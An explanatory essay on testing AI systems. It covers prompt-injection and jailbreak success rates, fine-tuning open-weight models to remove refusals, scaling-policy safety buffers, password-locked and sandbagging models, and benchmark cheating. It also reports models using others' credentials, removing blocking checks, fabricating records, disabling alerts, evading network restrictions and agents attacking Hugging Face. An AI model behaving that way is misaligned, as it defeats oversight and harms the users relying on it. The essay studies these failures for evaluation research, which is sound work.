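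Results also change with the setting. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the injections succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

Ignoring these differences can produce misleading rankings. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an older one. The researchers had taken the best of 392 replies to each request for their own attack, but only one reply for the older attack. With 392 replies, even a 1% chance per reply becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. In another comparison, the most successful attack on Llama 2 7B Chat, an old and small model, had a reported success rate of 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues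 got 83% by putting the plain requests to the model 50 times each, with no special attack. They used a slightly different judge, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone may account for much of the attack's reported success.

Comparisons are more informative when every model is given the same test. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for one such benchmark. Attackers who got 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a tenfold difference. Opus 5's rate for a single attempt was 0.2%, so comparing that with Sol's rate for 15 attempts would make the difference look a hundredfold.

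The automated judge can distort the rate too. If the true success rate is *α*, the rate the judge reports will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. It still reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. The problem is worse for rare failures. If attacks succeed 0.1% of the time, a judge that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will report about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

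### Training a copy to do its worst

A manufacturer learns how strong its gas cylinders are by bursting a few of them. The nearest equivalent for a model is to train a copy to be as dangerous as possible and measure what it can do. Developers have most reason to do this before releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that a company can restrict or withdraw a model it runs itself, but can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

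Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, fail. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, describes the tests, which assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained one copy to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then used the training system for OpenAI's own reasoning models to train copies to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking.

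To interpret the results, the team compared them with those of other models, mainly OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download.

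The biology copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and lower on the other three. On external tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The hacking copy was hardly better than the original gpt-oss, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

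One biology test, which asks open-ended questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, shows how far capability and propensity can diverge. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology copy beat OpenAI's approximate baseline of 20% for human experts. An ordinary user would get refusals, but a well-funded group that retrained the model could get the answers. Testing only the released model would not have measured how good those answers were.

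OpenAI didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their worst case and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But its training data was limited and its tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI having been right about o3. Wallace and colleagues warn about relative comparisons in general, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly more capable than the last.

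Other developers have since run similar tests. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained copies of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking tasks. The copies gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models provide. By the company's account, it did not also train the copies to be better at dangerous tasks, so this was a milder test than OpenAI's. Anthropic ran a comparable test on a closed model, Claude Opus 5. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a version without safeguards was still well below the capability needed to run an online influence campaign by itself, while the normal version refused the tasks.

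### OpenAI's three kinds of evidence

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes three kinds of evidence, each with its own limits, that the company uses to check whether its models behave as intended.

| Evidence | What OpenAI uses it for | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests, built around known failures | Comparing models and noticing when an old problem comes back | Failures that the tests don't cover, or what a model would do in real work if it behaves differently when it recognises a test |
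| Monitoring of training and of OpenAI's own use | Finding out what goes wrong in real tasks | Failures that the monitors miss or that are too rare to turn up quickly, what a model would have done if a safeguard hadn't stopped it, and how it behaves for people who work differently from OpenAI's researchers |
| Adversarial auditing, in which AI agents keep changing the task to draw out misbehaviour | Finding failures that are too rare, or too serious, to wait for in real use | How often those failures happen in real use |

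RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a news report on the post, adds that audit results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. OpenAI gives its auditing agents a lot of computing power. They have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking progress, and made up records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

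Monitoring caught a more everyday failure. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include security notifications and turned off the alerts. That misunderstanding would be hard to anticipate, but once someone has noticed it, they can write a test for it. OpenAI does the same with its auditors' discoveries, validating them and then building fixed tests that it can run on every new model.

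### Do the failures turn up again in use?

Developers have published little about whether the failures their red teams find also occur after release. One of the few direct checks compared OpenAI's Challenging Prompts with real rates and found that known failures did not reliably predict changes in use.

OpenAI's December account refers to another recent study, in which some models were especially prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about what an evaluator wants. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the tests made them look worse than they were. But models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use. The account gives no figures for either result. If the second result holds more widely, a test designed to provoke failures could help a developer choose the safer of two models even if it gets both failure rates wrong.

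OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways when employees began using it, although the company's existing tests hadn't revealed the problems. OpenAI paused access, built adversarial tests from the incidents, and reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that progress on adversarial tests carries over to use. However, the tests were based on failures that had already happened in real work, and OpenAI introduced new monitoring and other safeguards at around the same time. The result doesn't show that a failure invented by a red team would carry over in the same way.

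Anthropic's results for Opus 5 are less clear. Opus 5 scored better than Claude Mythos 5 on several measures in an automated audit designed to draw out bad behaviour. In internal use, Anthropic's monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. The rate for Mythos 5 was comparable, so the better audit score didn't come with a visibly lower rate of this misbehaviour. This doesn't contradict the audit, because the audit covers much more than these behaviours and employees may have given the two models different work.

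Outside researchers may soon have better evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi quotes the plans of Apollo Research, one of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. Apollo will check whether strong tests and red teaming can get models to subvert their developers' intentions, and separately whether models have tried to do so during internal use. Since it will examine both for the same company, it may be able to compare the results.

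### When is probing worth the effort?

The case for probing is strongest when even one failure is unacceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company has trained its frontier models without live internet access since its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and that teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the sealed systems. An average success rate is of little use here, because a single route out is a reason to fix the system. A random sample of the models' ordinary work would be a poor substitute for these attempts, since most of that work would never test the barriers. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that, for dangerous capabilities, expert red teaming takes longer than automated benchmarks but can explore complex scenarios more deeply and provide more externally valid evidence of risk.

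Relying on probing can direct attention to the wrong failures. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and found that some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, they thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if the model complied. A developer that trained its model to refuse all 160 would get a lower attack success rate and a less useful product, and hardly anyone would be safer. The failures that affect most users happen without an attacker. For example, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

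Which concern matters more depends largely on how much worse the rare failure is. If a model makes up a fact in 300 of every 100,000 replies and does something dangerous in one of every 10 million, the made-up facts are 30,000 times as common. The dangerous replies do more total harm only if they are, on average, more than 30,000 times as harmful. Help with a biological weapon would easily meet that condition, but a rude joke wouldn't. The calculation also assumes that the rate of dangerous replies stays the same, but attackers will try to raise it.

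In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) note that a test may lead to a risky release if it misses a dangerous capability, but may needlessly hold back a useful model if it is too strict. People may then stop trusting the test by the time a real danger appears. They recommend deciding which threats matter, and what level of capability would be dangerous, before designing the test.

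A developer can also use ordinary data to find out how much a red team's discovery matters. Suppose the tester fooled the payments chatbot with an invoice that listed two account numbers. The developer could check how many real invoices list two and run the chatbot on copies of them. If one invoice in 2,000 lists two account numbers, and the chatbot picks the wrong one on 1 in 50 of those invoices, about one payment in 100,000 will go to the wrong account without anyone trying to cause it.

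## Can an AI system be tested to a safety margin?

A shop can tolerate one misdirected payment in 100,000, but a model that successfully helps with a biological weapon even once could cause a catastrophe. Developers therefore want evidence that the model cannot give such help, with some margin to spare. Engineers get this kind of evidence about a gas cylinder from a proof test. AI companies have tried to get it by leaving a gap between the capability they measure and the capability they consider dangerous, and some have written this gap into their safety policies.

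### What the gap has to cover

The simplest margin is in capability. Evaluators set an alert level below the dangerous level, so that a model reaches it while still fairly harmless. A margin in effort guards against attackers who get more out of a model than the evaluators did. Evaluators create it by trying harder than any likely attacker would, or by giving themselves advantages, such as a copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Companies also need a margin in time, because they keep improving their models between tests.

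An invented example shows how the margins combine. Suppose experts judge that an agent would be dangerous if it could complete hacking jobs that take a skilled person 40 hours. The length of job that agents can complete doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, and the company tests every six months. Between tests, the length grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so the alert has to be at 40/2.8, or about 14 hours. If attackers could also get twice as much out of the agent as the evaluators did, the alert has to drop to about 7 hours. In general,

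$$A=\frac{T}{g\times 2^{\,b/d}}$$

where *T* is the dangerous level, *A* is the alert level, *g* is the factor by which attackers might outdo the evaluators, *b* is the time between tests, and *d* is the doubling time.

The company in this example has to act on an agent with less than a fifth of the dangerous ability, which is expensive if the alarm is false. It also has to guess every quantity on the right except *b*. If progress speeds up to a doubling every three months, an agent just under the 14-hour alert threshold could reach 57 hours before the next test.

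### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety policy built on thresholds of this kind, in September 2023, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an appraisal by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) contained all three margins, each with its own figures.

The company measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing needed to train a model without any improvements in training methods. It committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests so that they would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which those capabilities would appear.

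Suppose the tests trigger at an effective compute of 1 and models become dangerous at 6. A model just below 1 passes, and the company tests again after a fourfold increase, at just below 4. That model triggers the tests, but its effective compute can grow by another factor of 1.5 before it becomes dangerous, so training can continue while the evaluators finish their work. This assumes that the evaluators detect the ability as soon as it appears. If weak elicitation delays the trigger from 1 to 2, a model just below 2 passes, and the next test comes at almost 8, after the model has become dangerous.

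Anthropic set its margin in effort by counting a model as dangerous if further training and other improvements could bring it to the threshold for less than 1% of the cost of the original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit would be $1 million. Anthropic expected that an attacker who stole the model could remove its safety training within this budget, so a refusal in a test was not evidence that the model lacked the ability.

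Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, after about a year. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. In a review of that first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on rough predictions instead. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. One round of tests was three days late because the teams had used the time to improve their elicitation. Anthropic concluded that three months was too short for careful testing and extended the interval to six, which also gives the models more time to improve.

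The version of the policy in force since July 2026 has no numerical buffer. Anthropic describes its thresholds in words and acknowledges that it can't specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed one. It publishes an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If capability doubles every four months, it grows 1.7 to 2.8 times larger between regular assessments.

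The threshold for automated AI research shows why a margin is now hard to define. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The second condition is an effect on the world, and by the time Anthropic can observe it, it is too late for a warning. Anthropic partly allows for this by also counting an acceleration that it expects but has not yet observed. It also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it has not yet set any.

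Crossing a threshold also has less definite consequences than it did in 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. It now commits to delays only in some competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, though it may still choose to pause in others. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. That seems right, but a safety margin is of little use if nobody has to act when a model has used it up.

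### Alerts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its policy, it promised to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has evaluators set an "alert threshold" for each critical level, meant to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. The gap in capability between the alert threshold and the critical level therefore depends on the time between full assessments. The company may test more often or move the threshold if progress makes this "safety buffer" too small, but it gives no figure for the buffer like Anthropic's six.

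The company may also raise an alert threshold if a model reaches it but the evaluators judge that the model is still far from the critical level. A threshold that triggers too early does need adjusting, and Anthropic's original policy also allowed for this. But a company under pressure to release a model may find it easier to decide that the threshold was wrong than that the model is dangerous. An outside expert could check this only if the company published the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

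In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels", which sit below the critical levels and are easy to confuse with alerts. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of GovAI, explains the difference. An alert warns that something worse may be close, but a model at a tracked level is already a significant risk. The reviewer finds some of the definitions vague. For biological and similar weapons, the tracked and critical levels differ only in whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe", and the company doesn't explain where the boundary is. Without that boundary, evaluators can hardly measure how far a model is from the critical level.

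To allow a margin in effort, Google DeepMind gives its evaluators suitable tools and computing power, but accepts that outsiders may still put in much more effort than its evaluators did. AI research is an exception. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research, so it also uses its own progress there as evidence of what the models can do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a few tracked categories of capability, including biology and chemistry. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on that version, each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI specified safeguards for models that reach High but left the response to Critical for later. A model that reached High would thus give the company some warning that Critical was coming and time to prepare for it.

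In hacking, that time was about six months. GPT-5.3-Codex reached High in February 2026, and by August OpenAI had determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework at that point.

Even the safeguards required at High were disputed. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes an argument over whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards against the model misbehaving. Critics said it did, but OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also operate on their own for long periods, which this one had not been shown to do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July reportedly worked by themselves for days.

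### Measuring the elicitation gap

A test can miss much of what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early example, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of instances of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better software to work with, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

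If an evaluator had decided that a 50% success rate would be dangerous, the first result would have shown a tenfold safety margin, and new software would have eliminated it without any change to the model. New software rarely makes so large a difference, but Barnett and Thiergart note that scores on other benchmarks often rise steadily as people find better ways to use the same model.

Evaluators can measure part of the gap by improving the model's prompts and tools and retesting it. They test it after one day of this work, after ten days and after a hundred. If the success rate goes from 20% to 28% to 36%, they might forecast 44% after a thousand days. A developer can also have a second team, with more money, work on a random sample of the tasks, and use the difference in scores to correct the first team's score on the rest. After release, the developer can compare its forecast with what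 outsiders achieve, and allow for errors of similar size the next time.

These methods estimate what further effort of the same kind would achieve. They can't predict a new technique, and the jump from 5% to 71% did not continue a smooth trend. Records of past jumps could help. An evaluator who knew that one model in ten had gained a factor of five within a year could allow for that in the margin. Nobody can do this well until developers have kept such records for many models.

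The gap between what evaluators and attackers can do also depends on who the attacker is. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators might outdo attackers if evaluators can access and further train models without safety training, while the public can only send messages to a monitored product. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model, and it never exists for an open-weight model. To test its gpt-oss models before release, OpenAI trained them to be as harmful as possible. It was trying to match what a well-funded outsider could do, so it had no built-in advantage to use as a margin.

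### Models that hide what they can do

If a model deliberately performs worse than it can, spending more time on prompts may not show what it can do. Researchers have studied this by building models with a known hidden ability and testing which methods recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An evaluator without the password would see only the weak performance. Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the whole ability. It could also unlock abilities that the researchers hadn't demonstrated, even ones locked with a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's own attempts, they used reinforcement learning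 to reward the better ones. This also often worked, but less reliably.

In a later experiment, evaluators had the harder job of finding out which models were hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and elsewhere had one team train five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Looking at the models' internal activity was more promising, but the signals might have had explanations other than deliberate underperformance.

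Training again did much better than prompting. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task recovered full performance from the models that were hiding it. However, the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been. This matters to someone investigating whether a model underperformed deliberately, but an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do can use the higher score either way.

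In both experiments, the researchers knew what a good answer looked like. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this isn't the case for abilities beyond those of the people who write the demonstrations, such as finding a kind of security flaw that nobody has thought of. Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations, but the model must succeed occasionally. If a model shows a hidden ability once in a million attempts, there is about a 99% chance that 10,000 attempts will include no success to reward.

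The researchers also used ordinary training to make the models hide their abilities, and this behavior may be easier to undo than hiding that a model developed on its own. A model that understood what the extra training was for might resist it. These experiments therefore support a limited conclusion: because prompts alone can leave a large ability hidden, evaluators who have good examples of a dangerous task should train a copy of the model on them before concluding that it can't do the task.

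### When the tests run out of hard tasks

Showing a safety margin in capability also requires a test hard enough that the model could have scored much higher. If a model completes nearly every task, the test can't show how much more it could do. The best-known measure of AI agents, the "time horizon" published by the non-profit METR, now has this problem.

METR records how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that an agent completes half the time. If *h* is the agent's horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the agent's chance of success is

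$$P=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the same kind of curve that other researchers use to choose informative benchmark tasks, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the upper end of its 95% interval was 60 hours. With *β* set to 1 for simplicity, the formula shows why the interval is so wide:

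| Length of task | Chance of success if the horizon is 12 hours | Chance of success if the horizon is 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 98% |
| 4 hours | 75% | 94% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 83% |
| 36 hours | 25% | 63% |

On one-hour tasks, the two agents would look almost the same. An evaluator needs many long tasks to tell them apart, and METR has few. Opus 4.6 completed over 80% of METR's whole task set, and by early 2026 the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen tasks. METR regards any horizon estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set.

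In the earlier example, the company put its alert at 14 hours and the danger level at 40. An estimate of 12 hours is below the alert, but if its interval extends to 60 hours, it includes the danger level. The company could conclude from the test that the agent's horizon is probably below 40 hours, but it would have to decide how high that probability needs to be.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty, because an agent may pass a task by exploiting the way it is scored. In June 2026, METR gave three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring such runs. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four without cheating, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. By the formula above, these rates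 give horizons of about 13, 27 and 47 hours.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent could do the work. But it may hide a capability, since an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. The ability to find weaknesses in the scoring software could also be important in itself for forecasting dangerous behaviour.

More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. Having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks. UK AISI's cyber ranges, which simulate long attacks on networks, are one attempt at harder tests. If agents' horizons double every four months, tasks twice as long would stay hard enough for only about four more months, and evaluators may need that long to build them.

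Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's automated tests for one capability threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. The company therefore asked 16 of its researchers whether the model had that ability, and they said no. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It also published an analysis of the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, so that its case for safety wouldn't rest on those judgements alone.

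The researchers who answered know the work and had used the model, so their view is better evidence than another saturated benchmark. But they work for the company that wanted to release it, and a yes-or-no survey doesn't show how far the model is from the threshold. Sixteen people could all say no whether the model was a month or a year away from replacing a junior colleague.

### Is a lower bound enough?

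Anthropic conceded in its 2023 policy that nobody could set a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this undermines the use of tests to show that a model is safe. When a model succeeds at a task, evaluators know it has at least that much ability, but when it fails, they have no principled way to tell whether they drew out its full ability. A model that fails a dangerous task may have most of the skills it needs and be able to learn the missing one from information in its prompt.

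Their second argument is that a buffer might not work for future models. It works only if a milder ability reliably appears well before the dangerous one. But both could appear together if they have the same cause, such as a general improvement in planning. The gap might also be shorter than the interval between tests, or a new training method might produce a sudden jump in ability. In any of these cases, a developer could follow a policy like Anthropic's original one exactly and still get no warning.

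In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart are more optimistic about testing for human misuse than about testing for a model that acts against its developer. To judge misuse, evaluators only have to be better than human attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no person had managed to draw out, so evaluators would have to find nearly everything it can do. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one to outside experts. They say a developer that can't do this should stop development, even if the model passed every test.

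Some evaluation researchers reply that this asks for more certainty than any decision needs. They agree that no test will prove a model can't do something under any technique people might invent, but they say an evaluator could forecast the range of what a specified attacker could get the model to do. The attacker might be, for example, someone willing to spend a million dollars improving the model over several years. If the upper 95% limit of that range crossed the threshold, the developer would treat the model as dangerous. The evaluator would have to be right about how often such forecasts turn out too low, but wouldn't have to find the model's true maximum.

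The hacking example shows what such a forecast involves. Start with a measured horizon of 12 hours and an upper limit of 60, a factor of 5 higher. Suppose better tools are expected to double the horizon, and six months of progress to multiply it by 2.8. The central forecast for the best agent six months from now is 12 × 2 × 2.8, or about 68 hours. If each of those two factors could itself be too low by a factor of 2, and the three errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, then

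$$\text{upper limit}\approx 68\times e^{\sqrt{(\ln 5)^2+(\ln 2)^2+(\ln 2)^2}}\approx 450\text{ hours}$$

Even a perfect measurement of today's agent would lower the limit only to about 180 hours. Better tests alone therefore can't produce a tight bound on future agents. The developer also needs good evidence about progress and the elicitation gap.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed attempt proves nothing by itself, but their conclusion is too strong if it means that failures are no evidence. If a skilled team trained a copy of the model on good examples, spent more than most attackers could, and still got nowhere near the dangerous level, most people would reasonably become more confident that a criminal group would fail too. Engineers also rely on assumptions when they treat a proof test as evidence about performance in service. Their assumptions about cracks are much better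 supported, but the difference is one of degree.

The probabilistic reply is therefore convincing for human misuse, over a few months, of a model that the developer keeps on its own computers. The developer can retest such a model when new techniques appear and restrict it if the margin shrinks. The case is weaker for an open-weight model, because the forecast would have to cover every technique that people will ever apply to it. It is weakest for a model that may be hiding its abilities. Evaluators would base the forecast on how much extra effort had revealed in earlier models, and they can infer little from those results about a model that resists testing.

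Both sides would benefit from a record of forecasts that outsiders could check, because Barnett and Thiergart want assumptions in the open and a probabilistic bound is meaningless unless its error rate is known. But the record will take a long time to build. Suppose a developer publishes 20 forecasts, each with a claimed 5% chance of being too low, and none is. By the rule of three, the true chance could still be as high as about 15%. By the time the twentieth forecast had been checked, hardly anyone would still be using the model covered by the first.

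## How much does the result depend on the system around the model?

GPT-4 Turbo's score on a set of software flaws rose from 5% to 71% because of the software around it, so neither figure describes the model alone. A product's memory, instructions, filters and users can also change what the model does. Flight software poses a similar problem, so the US aviation regulator does not approve such software on its own.

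### Safety in a particular setting

Drawing on their work on aircraft and other critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that nobody can say whether a mechanism is safe without saying where it will operate, because the hazards are in its surroundings. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Software still has to meet general standards of coding and testing, just as the metal in a component has to be of good quality. Bloomfield and Rushby think much of the discussion about assuring AI concerns this kind of general quality and leaves out the setting.

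They describe the engineering of a critical system in eight simplified steps:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the crew.
2. State what the system must do in that environment.
3. Find the circumstances in which it could cause harm.
4. Write safety requirements, for example that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Check that the requirements deal with all the hazards.
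6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Combine the evidence into an "assurance case", an argument that others can challenge before the system enters service.

By their account, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure at step 7. Investigators have traced the failures to step 5 and sometimes to earlier steps. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the requirements did not address the hazard of a single faulty sensor, so testing the software against its specification would probably not have revealed the problem.

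Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this process is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The developer doesn't know where people will use the model, so the developer can't easily do steps 1 to 5. Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for any system that learns from data, because nobody understands in detail how such systems work. They conclude that the companies that build products on a model have to do the first five steps, and that model developers should ask which general claims about the model would help those companies most.

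They also recommend putting a "guard" around a component that engineers can't fully verify. A bank could add a short program that blocks any payment above $500, whatever its chatbot outputs. An engineer can check that program thoroughly without understanding the model.

### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so an AI model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It scores higher if it needs few actions compared with people. The non-profit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results on the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026.

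The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes forward from one move to the next, but it has to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and it uses "compaction", which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

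| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. They came from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is almost as large when both harnesses use the maximum. Effort makes a big difference with the Standard harness but hardly any with the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best Standard score by 34 points and cost less.

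ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one for comparing different companies' models. The other score measures how well a model does with memory features designed by its own developer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol was tested with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%. That is eight times Sol's score, whereas 99.9% is nearly thirteen times Sol's score.

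ARC Prize chose a generic harness because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who built the software around it. The Decoder reports a test that supports this concern, in which Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The concern applies less to the Provider Adapter, which manages memory in a general way and doesn't contain a strategy for any particular game.

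OpenAI had already run a more controlled comparison on GPT-5.6 Sol, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. Sol could see recent moves and brief notes about them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

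The model and the games stayed the same, so the harness caused the improvement. But OpenAI changed both settings at once, so the two scores don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also had an interest in a higher score, although ARC Prize's later results for Astra point the same way. ChatGPT and Codex use both settings, so the higher score is more useful to a customer who wants to know what those products can do.

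### Are harness effects always this large?

The games are an extreme case, because a player that keeps forgetting what it has learned will do badly. Results for coding agents vary more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long coding tasks, with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers often present a gain of 2 to 4 points as a meaningful advance in a model. A reader can't tell whether such a gain came from the model unless the developer discloses the harness.

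On the older SWE-bench leaderboard, the harness seems to matter about as much as the model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* finds that when one model appeared with several harnesses, its best and worst scores differed by a median of 15.6 points. When one harness appeared with several models, the median difference was 12.0 points. But different teams submitted these entries, and some worked harder than others. Even repeat submissions of the same model and harness differed by a median of 5.4 points.

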